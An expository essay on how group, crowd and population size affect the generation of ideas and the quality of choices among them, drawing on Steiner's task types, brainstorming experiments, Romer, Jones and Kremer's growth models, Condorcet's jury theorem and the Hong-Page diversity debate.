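# Group size, new ideas and the quality of decisions

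## Producing ideas and choosing among them

Juries weigh evidence together, design teams look for products that will sell, and whole societies improve their tools over centuries. Psychologists, economists, political theorists and anthropologists have all studied how the number of people involved affects such work. Some of this research is now called collective intelligence, which Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, describe as the problem of processing information scattered across many individuals. Their examples range from small teams to elections and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

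To solve a problem, a group has to come up with possible solutions and then choose one. A larger group can be better at one of these tasks and worse at the other.

Success in producing ideas depends on how many solutions the group generates and how good the best of them are, so bad ideas do little harm. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) point out in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* that most organisations looking for an innovation would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 100 that are merely good. The quality of a decision depends only on what the group picks, so a committee that votes for a mediocre proposal gains nothing from having had a brilliant one in front of it.

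### Groups, crowds and populations

"More people" can mean a larger group, crowd or population. A group is a set of people who work on the same problem or decide together, such as a committee or a laboratory. A crowd is a set of people whose separate judgements someone else collects and pools, as a pollster does, and its members need never meet. A population is everyone living in a society, most of whom never work together.

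The spread of skills and inventions often depends on the effective population, meaning the number of people who can learn from one another. Suppose 5,000 people live in each of two valleys with no path between them. The total population is 10,000, but a better fish trap invented in one valley can reach only 5,000 people, so each valley has an effective population of 5,000. A path between the valleys would raise the effective population to 10,000 with no change in the total.

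### What a group could do and what it does

The American social psychologist Ivan Steiner supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing group size. In *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, Steiner (1966) complained that researchers often failed to separate what groups accomplish from what they could accomplish. Working out what a group could accomplish requires knowing how its members' contributions combine, which depends on the task. In *Group Performance and Leadership*, Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012) describe the three task types from Steiner's later classification that psychologists have studied most.

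In an additive task, such as pulling a heavy weight on a rope, the group's result is the sum of what its members do. If the members are equally strong, doubling their number doubles the group's potential pull. Listing ideas is also additive, but two members who think of the same idea add only one to the list, so the potential number of different ideas grows more slowly than the group.

In a disjunctive task, the group must adopt one of the answers its members propose, as when friends try to solve a riddle. The group's potential is that of its best member. If each person has an independent 50% chance of finding the answer alone, the chance that at least one finds it is 75% for two people and 87.5% for three. For twenty it is above 99.999%, so a twenty-first person adds almost nothing.

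In a conjunctive task, the group succeeds only if every member does. Climbers roped together reach the top only if all of them get past the overhang, and they move at the pace of the slowest. A group's potential therefore falls as it grows. If each climber has a 90% chance of passing the overhang, a party of three has a 73% chance of getting everyone past it and a party of ten has a 35% chance. If the work can be divided, the group can reduce this effect, for instance by sending the best climbers ahead to fix ropes for the others.

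Process loss is the gap between what the members could achieve and what the group achieves, caused by poor coordination or weaker effort. Jorgensen (1973), in *Group Size*, gives Steiner's model as a subtraction:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck illustrate the need for such a baseline with invented figures. Individuals pull 100 kg on average and groups of four pull 105 kg. The group pulls more than one person, but four people pulling separately would have managed 400 kg in total, so the process loss is 295 kg. Total output can still rise as process loss grows. Ten people who pull 700 kg out of a possible 1,000 kg have lost 300 kg, but they still pull far more than any one of them could. Later writers added a term for process gains, since working together sometimes makes people try harder or think better.

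In a disjunctive task, process loss often occurs because the group chooses badly. Some problems have answers that everyone recognises as soon as somebody says them, which psychologists call a eureka effect. Without this effect, a group may reject the right answer even when one of its members proposes it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study in which E. Paul Torrance gave a problem to three-man US Air Force crews, each with a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. When the pilot had the correct solution before the discussion, the crew failed to adopt it in one case out of ten. When the gunner, who had the lowest status, had the solution, a third of the crews failed to adopt it. By Steiner's measure, the crews' potential was the same in both cases, since one member had the answer.

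### The best of ten, a hundred and a thousand ideas

A small calculation shows how producing ideas and choosing among them combine. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and each new idea is an independent draw from it. If we measure quality in standard deviations above the average idea, about two thirds of ideas lie between −1 and +1.

How good is the best of N ideas likely to be? No simple exact formula exists, but computers can find the value numerically, and the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the expected best of 10 draws at 1.54 and the expected best of 100 at 2.51. For larger numbers Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a close approximation:

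expected best of N ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

For 1,000 ideas this comes to 3.24. The average stays at zero in all three collections, so anyone who judged them by their average would see no difference.

The benefit of adding ideas diminishes quickly. Adding 90 ideas to a list of 10 raises the expected quality of the best idea by 0.97 standard deviations, and adding 900 more raises it by another 0.73. A new idea improves the best only if it beats every idea already on the list, which happens less often as the list grows.

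So far the calculation assumes that somebody can tell which idea is best. Suppose instead that the chooser gives each idea a rating, that ratings also follow a bell curve, and that they correlate with true quality at r, where 1 means perfect judgement and 0 means pure guesswork. An idea rated z standard deviations above average then has an expected quality of r × z, because part of any high rating is luck. The chooser takes the idea with the highest rating. Since the ratings are themselves N draws from a bell curve, the highest of them lies, on average, as far above the mean as the best of N ideas does. Hence:

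expected quality of the pick = r × expected best of N

| Number of ideas | r = 1 (perfect choice) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.65 |

If the quality of ideas is normally distributed, someone who can always identify the best of 10 ideas will choose one that is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. Someone whose judgments correlate at 0.5 with true quality will average only 1.25 when choosing from 100 ideas, and would need about 575 to match the first person's result.

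By the same rule, a group that goes from 10 ideas to 100 ends up with a better pick only if its r stays above 61% of its earlier value (1.54 divided by 2.51). For a group that goes from 100 to 1,000, the threshold is 77%. The larger the pool already is, the smaller the decline in judgement that would cancel the benefit of enlarging it further.

These results rest on simplifications. Ideas are rarely independent, because people with the same training think of similar things. Girotra and colleagues note that similar ideas tend to be of similar quality, so 100 of them may be equivalent to far fewer than 100 independent ideas. Quality may also have a longer upper tail than a bell curve, with a few ideas worth thousands of times the average, in which case producing many ideas helps more than the table suggests. Finally, the calculation holds average quality fixed, but people who join a growing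 group may have better or worse ideas than those already in it.

### How well people choose among their own ideas

Girotra and colleagues measured r. They asked 44 students from a product design course at the University of Pennsylvania to invent products for the student market, in groups of four. In one arrangement, the four worked together for thirty minutes. In the other, each person worked alone for ten minutes and the four then met for twenty. Every student took part in both arrangements. Each group had five more minutes to agree on its five best ideas. Outside judges (41 business students and 88 potential customers) scored the ideas on ten-point scales.

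Starting alone raised output from about 12 ideas per group to about 28. It also raised the business-value rating of the top five ideas from 5.18 to 6.03. Most of that advantage disappeared when the groups chose among their ideas. Their rankings correlated with the judges' at only 0.16 to 0.18 when members had started alone, and at 0.08 to 0.10 when they had worked together throughout. The five ideas the groups selected averaged 4.63 for business value when members had started alone and 4.77 when they had not, a difference well within the range of chance. Customers did rate the selected ideas modestly higher when members had started alone, at 4.95 against 4.63.

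With a correlation as low as 0.18, a pick from 28 ideas should be only about 0.36 standard deviations above the average idea, while a perfect chooser with just 12 ideas would expect a pick 1.63 standard deviations above it. Every group had four members, so the experiment tests whether having more ideas leads to better picks, but not whether having more people does.

Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, ran a similar comparison in Amsterdam, with students in threes suggesting improvements to the teaching of psychology. Those who worked apart produced 57 different ideas between them on average, against 27 for those who worked together. They also produced 13 good ideas against 4, where a good idea was above average in both originality and feasibility. Yet neither kind of group chose better favourites than the other. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) published the work as *Productivity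 is not enough* and reported that selection was not significantly better than chance. The participants were nevertheless satisfied with their selections, and those who had chosen together were more satisfied than those who had chosen alone.

In that comparison, the students who worked apart also chose apart, each from their own list, so nobody had all 57 ideas to pick from. In two other experiments that Rietzschel describes, people came together to choose from the pooled list. In one, by Vicky Putman and Paul Paulus, the groups with longer lists selected more original ideas, though not more feasible ones. In the other, by Corinne Faure, the groups with longer lists chose no better than the rest. A bigger pool therefore sometimes helps, but by much less than one would expect from the number of good ideas in it.

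These correlations come from students who had little time and nothing at stake, so they should not be generalised to all human judgement. A company can achieve a much higher r by building prototypes and testing them on customers. For problems with a eureka effect, r is close to 1 even without such testing, because people recognise the right answer once they see it. In such cases the group mainly lacks ideas, and more people trying should help. When nobody can tell a good answer from a plausible one, more ideas mostly add wrong answers that the group might choose.

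### Four positions on group size

None of this settles how many people a given problem needs. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016) reports that neither theory nor evidence consistently favours larger or smaller teams for complex tasks. Four positions recur in the wider literature.

One view is that more people produce more ideas, and that the whole population gains from each discovery because ideas are non-rival (any number of people can use one at once without using it up). Another is that larger groups judge better because separate errors tend to cancel when a group pools its members' judgements, an argument that the jury theorem makes exact for majority votes. A third view, opposed to both, is that growth in numbers lowers quality because new members know less, repeat one another's mistakes or take more effort to coordinate than they contribute.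 Others think that organisation matters more than number. Yang and Sandberg take a similar view, concluding that the way people interact counts for more than their individual skill.

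## The case that more people produce more ideas

Economists who hold that more people produce more ideas start from the premises that each additional person has some chance of discovering something useful and that everyone else can then use the discovery. The English economist William Petty made the first point in 1682, when he wrote that an ingenious man is more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400. If one person in a million has the talent for a particular discovery, the chance of finding at least one is 98% among 4 million people and 0.04% among 400. Thomas Jefferson made the second point in 1813, when he compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another, which leaves the first no dimmer.

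*Growth and Ideas* (2004), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, traces how these premises became a theory. In the 1960s, Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus both built models in which population growth drives the long-run growth of income per person. Nordhaus called this a "peculiar result". Phelps came to believe it, and wrote in 1968 that he would not rerun history with half the population "for fear of losing Mozart in the process". Julian Simon later brought the argument to a wide readership, when public debate mostly concerned the dangers of overpopulation.

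### Why one idea can serve everyone

Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, explained in 1990 why ideas affect growth differently from other goods. Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use of them limits another's. A surgeon operating on one patient, for example, cannot operate on another. Ideas are non-rival, so any number of people can use the same one at once. One of Romer's favourite examples is oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and a little sugar that saves children with diarrhoea from fatal dehydration. Each child needs their own sugar and salt, but once somebody worked out the right proportions, parents everywhere could use them.

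Romer's main argument concerns what happens when a firm copies itself, and Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, illustrates it with an antibiotic. To double its output, the maker can build a second laboratory with the same equipment, the same ingredients and equally skilled chemists. It does not have to invent the antibiotic again. If A is the stock of ideas, X is all the rival inputs and F gives the output they produce together, then:

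F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X)

Economists call this constant returns to scale. If the firm also doubles its stock of ideas, and the extra ideas are useful, output more than doubles:

F(2A, 2X) > 2 × F(A, X)

Rival inputs and ideas together therefore have increasing returns to scale.

The number of ideas matters for average income because many people can use the same idea at once. A new computer makes one worker more productive, but the first spreadsheet program could do that for any number of workers. If a country doubles both its population and its computers, it has as many computers per worker as before. If the larger population also doubles the stock of ideas, every worker has twice as many ideas to use.

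A larger population also leaves less land and fewer minerals for each person. Jones and Romer (2010), in *The New Kaldor Facts*, accept this drawback but argue that the benefit of more ideas has outweighed it in the long run. They cite rising average incomes and the growth of trade and cities, which suggests that people gain from contact with many others.

### How quickly ideas accumulate

Growth economists describe the discovery of ideas with an equation called the idea production function. A common version is:

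growth rate of A = α × (sN)^λ × A^(−β)

- **A** is the stock of ideas, which economists infer from total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.
- **N** is the population and **s** is the share of it that does research, so sN is the number of researchers.
- **α** (alpha) is a constant for how productive research is. Since A includes only ideas that people put to use, α also reflects how well they choose among the ideas they have.
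- **λ** (lambda) is how research output responds to the number of people researching at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles their output. If λ is 0.75, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work, doubling them raises output by only 68%.
- **β** (beta) is how much harder further proportional growth becomes as the stock of ideas rises. If β is 0, it becomes no harder. If β is 3, the same number of researchers produce one eighth of the growth rate once A has doubled.

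Suppose the research share s stays fixed and the population grows at a rate n. For A to grow at a steady rate g, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant, so (sN)^λ must rise as fast as A^β. The first of these grows at λ × n and the second at β × g. Setting them equal gives the long-run result:

g = λn / β

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) takes λ = 1 and β = 3 from case studies of whether research is getting harder. With these values, if the population grows by 1% a year, ideas grow by a third of a percent a year, and so does income per person in the simplest version of the model. Income per person then doubles in about 208 years, or in about 104 years if the population grows by 2% a year.

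Doubling the share of people who work in research, s, speeds up growth for a while, but growth then returns to λn/β. With the same values, the stock of ideas ends up 26% larger than it would otherwise have been (2 to the power of 1/3). Countries can raise s for decades and grow faster than λn/β while they do, but s cannot exceed 100%, so in this model only a growing population can sustain steady growth forever.

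A constant population still makes progress, but more and more slowly. If the stock of ideas is growing by 1% a year when the population stops growing, it doubles in about 230 years and takes almost 1,900 more years to double again.

The N in the formula is everyone whose ideas a country can use, which is close to what the previous section called the effective population. The formula is therefore consistent with the fact that the most populous countries are not the richest. Taiwan, for example, uses inventions from all over the world, so the size of its own population is a poor guide to how fast it will grow. A fair test needs either the whole world or places with no contact between them.

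### A million years of population growth

Michael Kremer's model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines the idea production function with Thomas Malthus's claim that the means of subsistence limit population.

The model assumes a fixed amount of land, so adding people lowers income per person because each has less land to work. If land earns a third of output, income per person is proportional to A × N^(−1/3), where A is the level of technology and N is the population. The population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so it settles at the largest size that current technology can support at that income. A 1% improvement in technology allows the population to grow by 3%, which brings income per person back to where it was.

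A larger population in turn makes technology grow faster. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, so technology grows at a rate of k × N, where k is inventiveness per person. This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0. Since population grows three times as fast as technology, its growth rate is 3k × N. Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate, whereas under ordinary exponential growth the rate is constant.

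Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population since one million BC, which rise from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, 545 million in 1600 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Growth averaged 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1 and 0.073% a year from then until 1600, and it reached 2% a year in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with growth 0.52 percentage points faster, with a standard error of 0.03. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when Kremer gave long periods more weight.

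The pattern does not hold for recent decades. With 4.45 billion people in 1980, the fitted line gives population growth of 2.3% a year, but the actual rate over the following decade was 1.8%. Kremer explains the gap by dropping the assumption that population adjusts instantly. Once technology improves faster than people can multiply, incomes rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children.

Population figures from before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology and may contain large errors. Random errors, however, would tend to hide the pattern Kremer found, in which larger populations grew faster. If scholars underestimate the population in one period, growth to the next period looks too fast, and a small population appears to go with rapid growth. Kremer also found a positive relationship between population and growth in three other sets of estimates, with coefficients between 0.50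 and 0.82.

A harder problem is that trade, writing and other things grew along with population and may have sped up invention in their own right. Kremer examined one rival explanation, in which technology accelerates by itself. To fit the historical record, each doubling of technology would have had to make its growth about eight times faster. Technology doubled after the Second World War with no such acceleration, which counts against this explanation. Kremer concedes, however, that some other variable, or a series of particular historical events, might also explain the data.

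### Regions that rising seas separated

Kremer's other comparison comes closer to a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, which by his account almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Kremer assumes that all four began with similar technology and a similar number of people per square kilometre. The larger regions would then have had more inventors, and by 1500 they should have had better technology and denser populations. His estimates for about 1500 are as follows.

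| Region | People per km² | Population | Land area (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 4.85 | 407 million | 84 million |
| Americas | 0.36 | 14 million | 38 million |
| Australia | 0.026 | 200,000 | 7.7 million |
| Tasmania | 0.018 to 0.074 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 68,000 |

Larger landmasses had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On the much smaller Flinders Island, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

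Four regions can be ranked in 24 orders, so if population had no effect on technology, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island lowers it to 1 in 120. These probabilities hold only if nothing else about a larger region advances its technology. But larger landmasses also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals that people can domesticate, which could produce the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference.

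The density figures are weaker evidence than the ranking of technologies. The range for Tasmania extends above and below the figure for Australia, though Kremer argues that Tasmania's density is probably lower after adjusting for land quality, since over half of Australia is desert. When he set the model to match the Old World's density, it gave 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table. The comparison therefore supports the claim that larger populations invent more, but it does not reliably show how much more. Kremer also warns against reading the model as a call for a larger population, since it leaves out exhaustible resources and any ultimate limit to technology.

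### What happens if the population shrinks

Kremer's data cover a period in which the world's population nearly always grew. In rich countries women now have fewer than two children on average, which is too few to keep a population constant without immigration. Jones cites 2019 averages of 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

Jones asked what the idea production function implies if the world's population falls at a steady rate η (eta). The stock of ideas then approaches a ceiling:

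final A = starting A × (1 + βg₀ / (λη))^(1/β)

Here g₀ is the growth rate of ideas when the decline begins. If ideas are growing by 1% a year at that point and the population then shrinks by 1% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3 as before, the expression in brackets is 4 and its cube root is 1.59. Income per person therefore never rises more than 59% above its starting level. After a century, the population is down to 37% of its original size and income per person is up by 43%. If ideas had kept growing by 1% a year, income per person would have risen by 170%. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, after the book *Empty Planet* by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

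The ceiling exists because a shrinking population can do only a limited amount of research in total. If the population falls by 1% a year forever, the total number of years lived from then on is about 100 for each person alive at the start. A constant population has no such limit, even if it is small. There is still a ceiling if ideas never become harder to find (β = 0), but it is higher, at 2.7 times the starting income.

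In Jones's model, a society might let this happen because parents value their children but don't consider the ideas those children might give to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society as a whole. A planner who considered those ideas would choose more births if they acted early enough. After a long decline, new ideas are so few relative to the existing stock that the planner may also choose a shrinking population. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) offers a less bleak outlook. Population growth still drives long-run growth, but productivity can outpace a falling population if research is effective enough.

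Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, brought this argument to a general audience in their book *After the Spike* (2025). They give the example of kangaroo mother care, a way of caring for babies with low birth weight that began in Colombia in 1978. Many people have refined it since, and it now saves babies in India. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Key Takeaways from "After the Spike"* (2025) describes a public event where Geruso imagined the whole world converging on the American birth rate of 1.6 children for every two adults. The world's population would then fall by two thirds every century, or about 1.1% a year, which is close to the rate in the example above. Geruso concluded that "a populous world is a more prosperous world" because people are the source of new ideas.

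This scenario depends on birth rates staying low for a very long time. Population Matters' *After the Spike*, a critique of the book by a charity that campaigns on population and consumption, notes that the United Nations expects about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s and only slightly fewer in 2100. Geruso told the Aspen audience that the effects of artificial intelligence will arrive within years, while the population is still growing. He may be right about the timing, but if machines can do research, the number of researchers no longer depends on the number of people.

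### Education or headcount

Population Matters also objects that innovation comes from access to education and to careers in science. It cites a UNESCO figure of 251 million children and young people out of school. In low-income countries, 33% of school-age children and young people are out of school, compared with 3% in high-income countries. *Confronting Low Fertility Rates and Population Decline* (2024), a column by David Bloom and others that the website Naked Capitalism republished, similarly argues that the idea production function in the models should include the number of healthy and well-educated people, not simply the number of people.

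Economists call people's education, skills and health their human capital. If h is the average amount per person, the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = α × (s × h × N)^λ × A^(−β)

Long-run growth is then λ × (n + growth rate of h) / β. Suppose the population falls by 1% a year but h rises by 1.5% a year. Research input still grows by 0.5% a year. If λ = 1 and β = 3, income per person grows by 0.17% a year, with no upper limit.

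Several economists have built models along these lines. Boikos, Bucci and Sequeira (2022), in *May Human Capital Rescue the Empty Planet?*, argue that pessimistic results like Jones's depend on counting only raw labour as an input to research. Holger Strulik argues in *Long-Run Economic Growth Despite Population Decline* (2024) that growth can continue as population falls. Bucci and Prettner, in *Endogenous Depopulation and Economic Growth*, model parents who choose between having more children and investing more in each. They find that education can sustain growth in a shrinking population under certain conditions. *R&D-based Growth in the Post-modern Era* uses the same choice to explain why faster income growth has accompanied slower population growth, a pattern that is hard to explain with models that consider only the number of people.

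Jones replies that h would have to keep rising forever. Each generation starts learning from scratch, and people can spend only so many years in school. Sixteen years of education may make each generation highly skilled, but it is hard to see why the same sixteen years should make each one a fixed percentage more skilled than the last. If the returns to schooling diminish, h levels off and the falling population again determines the outcome. Students now learn better science than their grandparents did, but in the model that improvement comes from the larger stock of ideas, A, so including it in h would count it twice.

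*Does human capital compensate for population decline?* reports evidence that better education and health offset only part of the total human capital lost when fertility falls. In the 50 countries with the greatest population decline, a 1% fall in the fertility rate raises average human capital by only 0.054%, according to the Vienna University of Economics and Business. If a 1% fall in fertility makes the next generation about 1% smaller, this gain offsets roughly a twentieth of the loss.

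The objection is much stronger over the next few decades than over centuries. With 251 million young people out of school, the number of people able to do research could rise for a long time after the population begins to fall. But the equation multiplies h by N, so better education also increases each additional person's expected contribution.

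## The case that larger groups judge better

Kremer's model and others like it predict how many ideas a population will have, but not how well people choose among them. The arguments that larger groups choose better come mostly from mathematics, and the oldest is about voting.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies to groups that decide by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions:

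- There are two options, and one of them is correct.
- Every voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct option, and p is above one half.
- The votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right tells you nothing about whether another is.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with group size (counting only odd-sized groups, to rule out ties) and approaches 1.

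Take three voters with p = 0.6. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, slightly more than one voter alone. The same calculation for larger groups and other values of p gives these probabilities of a correct majority:

| Voters | p = 0.4 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 |
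|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 10,001 | almost 0 | 0.98 | almost 1 |

When p is 0.6, about 61 of 101 voters should be right, and the majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right. When p is 0.4, only about 40 should be right, so the majority is almost certain to be wrong. Adding voters makes the group more reliable if p is above one half and less reliable if p is below it.

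When there are more than two options, a large group can judge well even if each voter is right less than half the time. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that if the option with the most votes wins, each voter only has to be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. For example, if voters choose the right option 40% of the time and each of two wrong options 30% of the time, a large enough group will almost always choose correctly. If there are only two options and voters are right 40% of the time, a large group will usually choose wrongly.

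The assumption that votes are independent can fail even when jurors vote in secret and never speak to each other, because they may all have heard the same lying witness. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but defends the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

In *The collective intelligence of random small crowds*, Vercammen, Ji and Burgman (2019) applied this kind of voting to an intelligence test. They posted its 60 multiple-choice puzzles on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and collected about 8,100 answers from 221 workers. For each puzzle, they drew between 1 and 24 answers at random and took the most common one. One answer per puzzle produced an average IQ score, six produced a score of about 115, one standard deviation above average, and further answers added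 less and less.

Fifty of the workers had completed the whole test, so Vercammen and colleagues could also compare groups with their own members. Groups of more than six reliably beat their average member. No group did measurably better than its best member, but someone who hires strangers online cannot know in advance who that is. The test suited the method well, because each puzzle had one right answer and the workers could not influence each other.

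### Averaging estimates

The classic example for numerical estimates is a competition at a country fair to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, which the English scientist Francis Galton reported on in 1907. The median guess, the middle one when all the guesses are put in order, was within 1% of the true weight. Most later theory uses the mean instead.

Suppose each estimate is the true value plus a random error, that the errors are independent, and that their standard deviation is σ. The sum of N such errors has a variance of Nσ². Taking the mean divides the sum by N and its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. Therefore:

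standard deviation of the crowd's error = σ / √N

If individual errors have a standard deviation of 40 kg, the standard deviation falls to 20 kg for the mean of 4 estimates and to 4 kg for the mean of 100. Halving the error always takes four times as many people. Averaging reduces only random error, so if people overestimate by 10 kg on average, the crowd's estimate will settle 10 kg too high however many people join.

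Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, has popularised an identity that needs no assumptions about randomness:

(crowd's error)² = average of (individual error)² − diversity

The crowd's estimate is the mean of the individual estimates, and diversity is their average squared distance from that mean. Suppose a jar holds 50 coins and three people guess 44, 53 and 59.

| Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
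|---|---|---|
| 44 | 36 | 64 |
| 53 | 9 | 1 |
| 59 | 81 | 49 |
| Mean: 52 | Average: 42 | Average: 38 |

The crowd is off by 2, and its squared error of 4 equals the average squared error, 42, minus the diversity, 38. If the three had made errors of the same size but all in one direction, guessing 53, 56 and 59, the average squared error would still be 42, but diversity would be only 6 and the crowd would be off by 6.

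Diversity cannot be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. In *Making the Difference*, Page uses this kind of reasoning to argue that a diverse workforce makes business sense.

More diversity doesn't always help. If the person who guessed 59 had guessed 68, diversity would rise from 38 to 98, but the average squared error would rise from 42 to 123 and the crowd would be off by 5 instead of 2. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, criticises writers who treat diversity and average error as if one could change while the other stayed fixed. The identity also holds for a crowd of any size, so it is a reason to prefer a larger one only if the additional people raise diversity by more than they raise the average squared error.

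### Diverse problem-solvers against the best ones

Voting and averaging combine answers that people already have. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, instead model people who improve on one another's solutions. In their computer simulation, 2,000 possible solutions lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver follows a list of three different step sizes from 1 to 12. One with the list (1, 4, 11) checks the solution one place ahead and moves there if it is better, then tries four places ahead, then eleven, and repeats the cycle until no step improves the solution. In a group, each member starts where the last one got stuck, and the group stops when nobody can improve the solution.

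There are 1,320 possible lists. Hong and Page ranked them by how well they did alone, then compared a group of the best with a group chosen at random. In one typical run, the ten best averaged 87.1 individually and the ten random ones 85.6. Working as groups, the random ones did better, as these averages over 50 trials show:

| Members | Step sizes | Best performers | Random group |
|---|---|---|---|
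| 10 | 1 to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 1 to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 1 to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

A group can get stuck only at a solution where every member is stuck. The best performers tend to have similar lists, so they get stuck at the same solutions.

Doubling the random group from 10 to 20 raised its score by only 0.19. Each random list has a one in four chance of containing any particular step size, so ten lists together contain 11.3 of the 12 on average, and ten more can add little. The best performers' lists overlapped more, and doubling that group raised its score by 1.22.

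Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. They assumed that no problem-solver makes a solution worse, that none can always find the best solution alone, that somebody can improve any solution short of the best, and that one problem-solver is better on average than all the rest. They argued that under these conditions there are always group sizes at which a group drawn at random from a big pool beats an equally large group of the pool's best performers.

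In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson replied that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem fails if two solutions can be equally good, because members may keep swapping one for the other without getting closer to the best, but ruling out ties fixes this.

Thompson shows that the corrected theorem is trivial by imagining six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls produce a random group that almost certainly includes all six. The rival group is the best fifty results from 10,000 rolls, which are almost certainly fifty copies of the single best problem-solver. In the model, fifty copies do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares everyone working together with one person working alone, after assuming that everyone together always succeeds and that one person sometimes fails. Real applicants are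 not identical copies, so an employer choosing among them learns nothing from the theorem.

Thompson also reran the simulation and concluded that the random groups succeeded because of their randomness. When she built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median random group.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) defend Hong and Page's simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. In their replication, nine random problem-solvers beat the nine best on 97.6% of 1,000 random landscapes (sets of solution values). They attribute this to the number of different step sizes among a group's members. Hong and Page's measure of diversity does not capture this well, since it treats (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different even though they contain the same step sizes. Groups built to include as many step sizes as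 possible beat the random groups, which suggests that randomness itself does not explain the result.

Thompson is right that the theorem is no guide to hiring, but her explanation of the simulation fails this test. A different weakness of the simulation is that its "best" performers are mostly lucky, whereas an expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind. On a random landscape, neighbouring solutions have unrelated values, so a list that does well on one landscape is no more likely than any other to do well on the next.

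Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother by setting random values only every few places and joining them with straight lines. Once the average gap between these values exceeded four places, groups of the best performers narrowly beat random groups. Success on one landscape also began to predict success on another. Random groups regained the lead when the largest available step was at least about three times the gap. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication and analysis, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

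### Landemore's argument for including everyone

Hong and Page compared groups of equal size, so their result does not by itself favour larger groups. The political theorist Hélène Landemore connects it to group size in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), arguing that including more people tends to bring in more cognitive diversity, meaning more ways of seeing a problem, searching for solutions and predicting outcomes. She concludes that, other things being equal, a more inclusive group should make better decisions, and democracy should outperform rule by a few.

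Landemore divides democratic decisions into discussion and voting. She relies on Hong and Page's problem-solving result for discussion, and illustrates it with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one doubtful juror starts a discussion that leads the others to abandon a mistaken guilty verdict. She relies on their work on prediction for voting. If some voters judge a presidential candidate on social policy and others on economic policy, they will tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when the votes are added up.

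In later work that Romaniega quotes, Landemore argues against simply selecting a small group of people who think differently, because nobody knows which problems a society will face or whose way of thinking it will need. In her view, including everyone is the easiest way to get the necessary variety.

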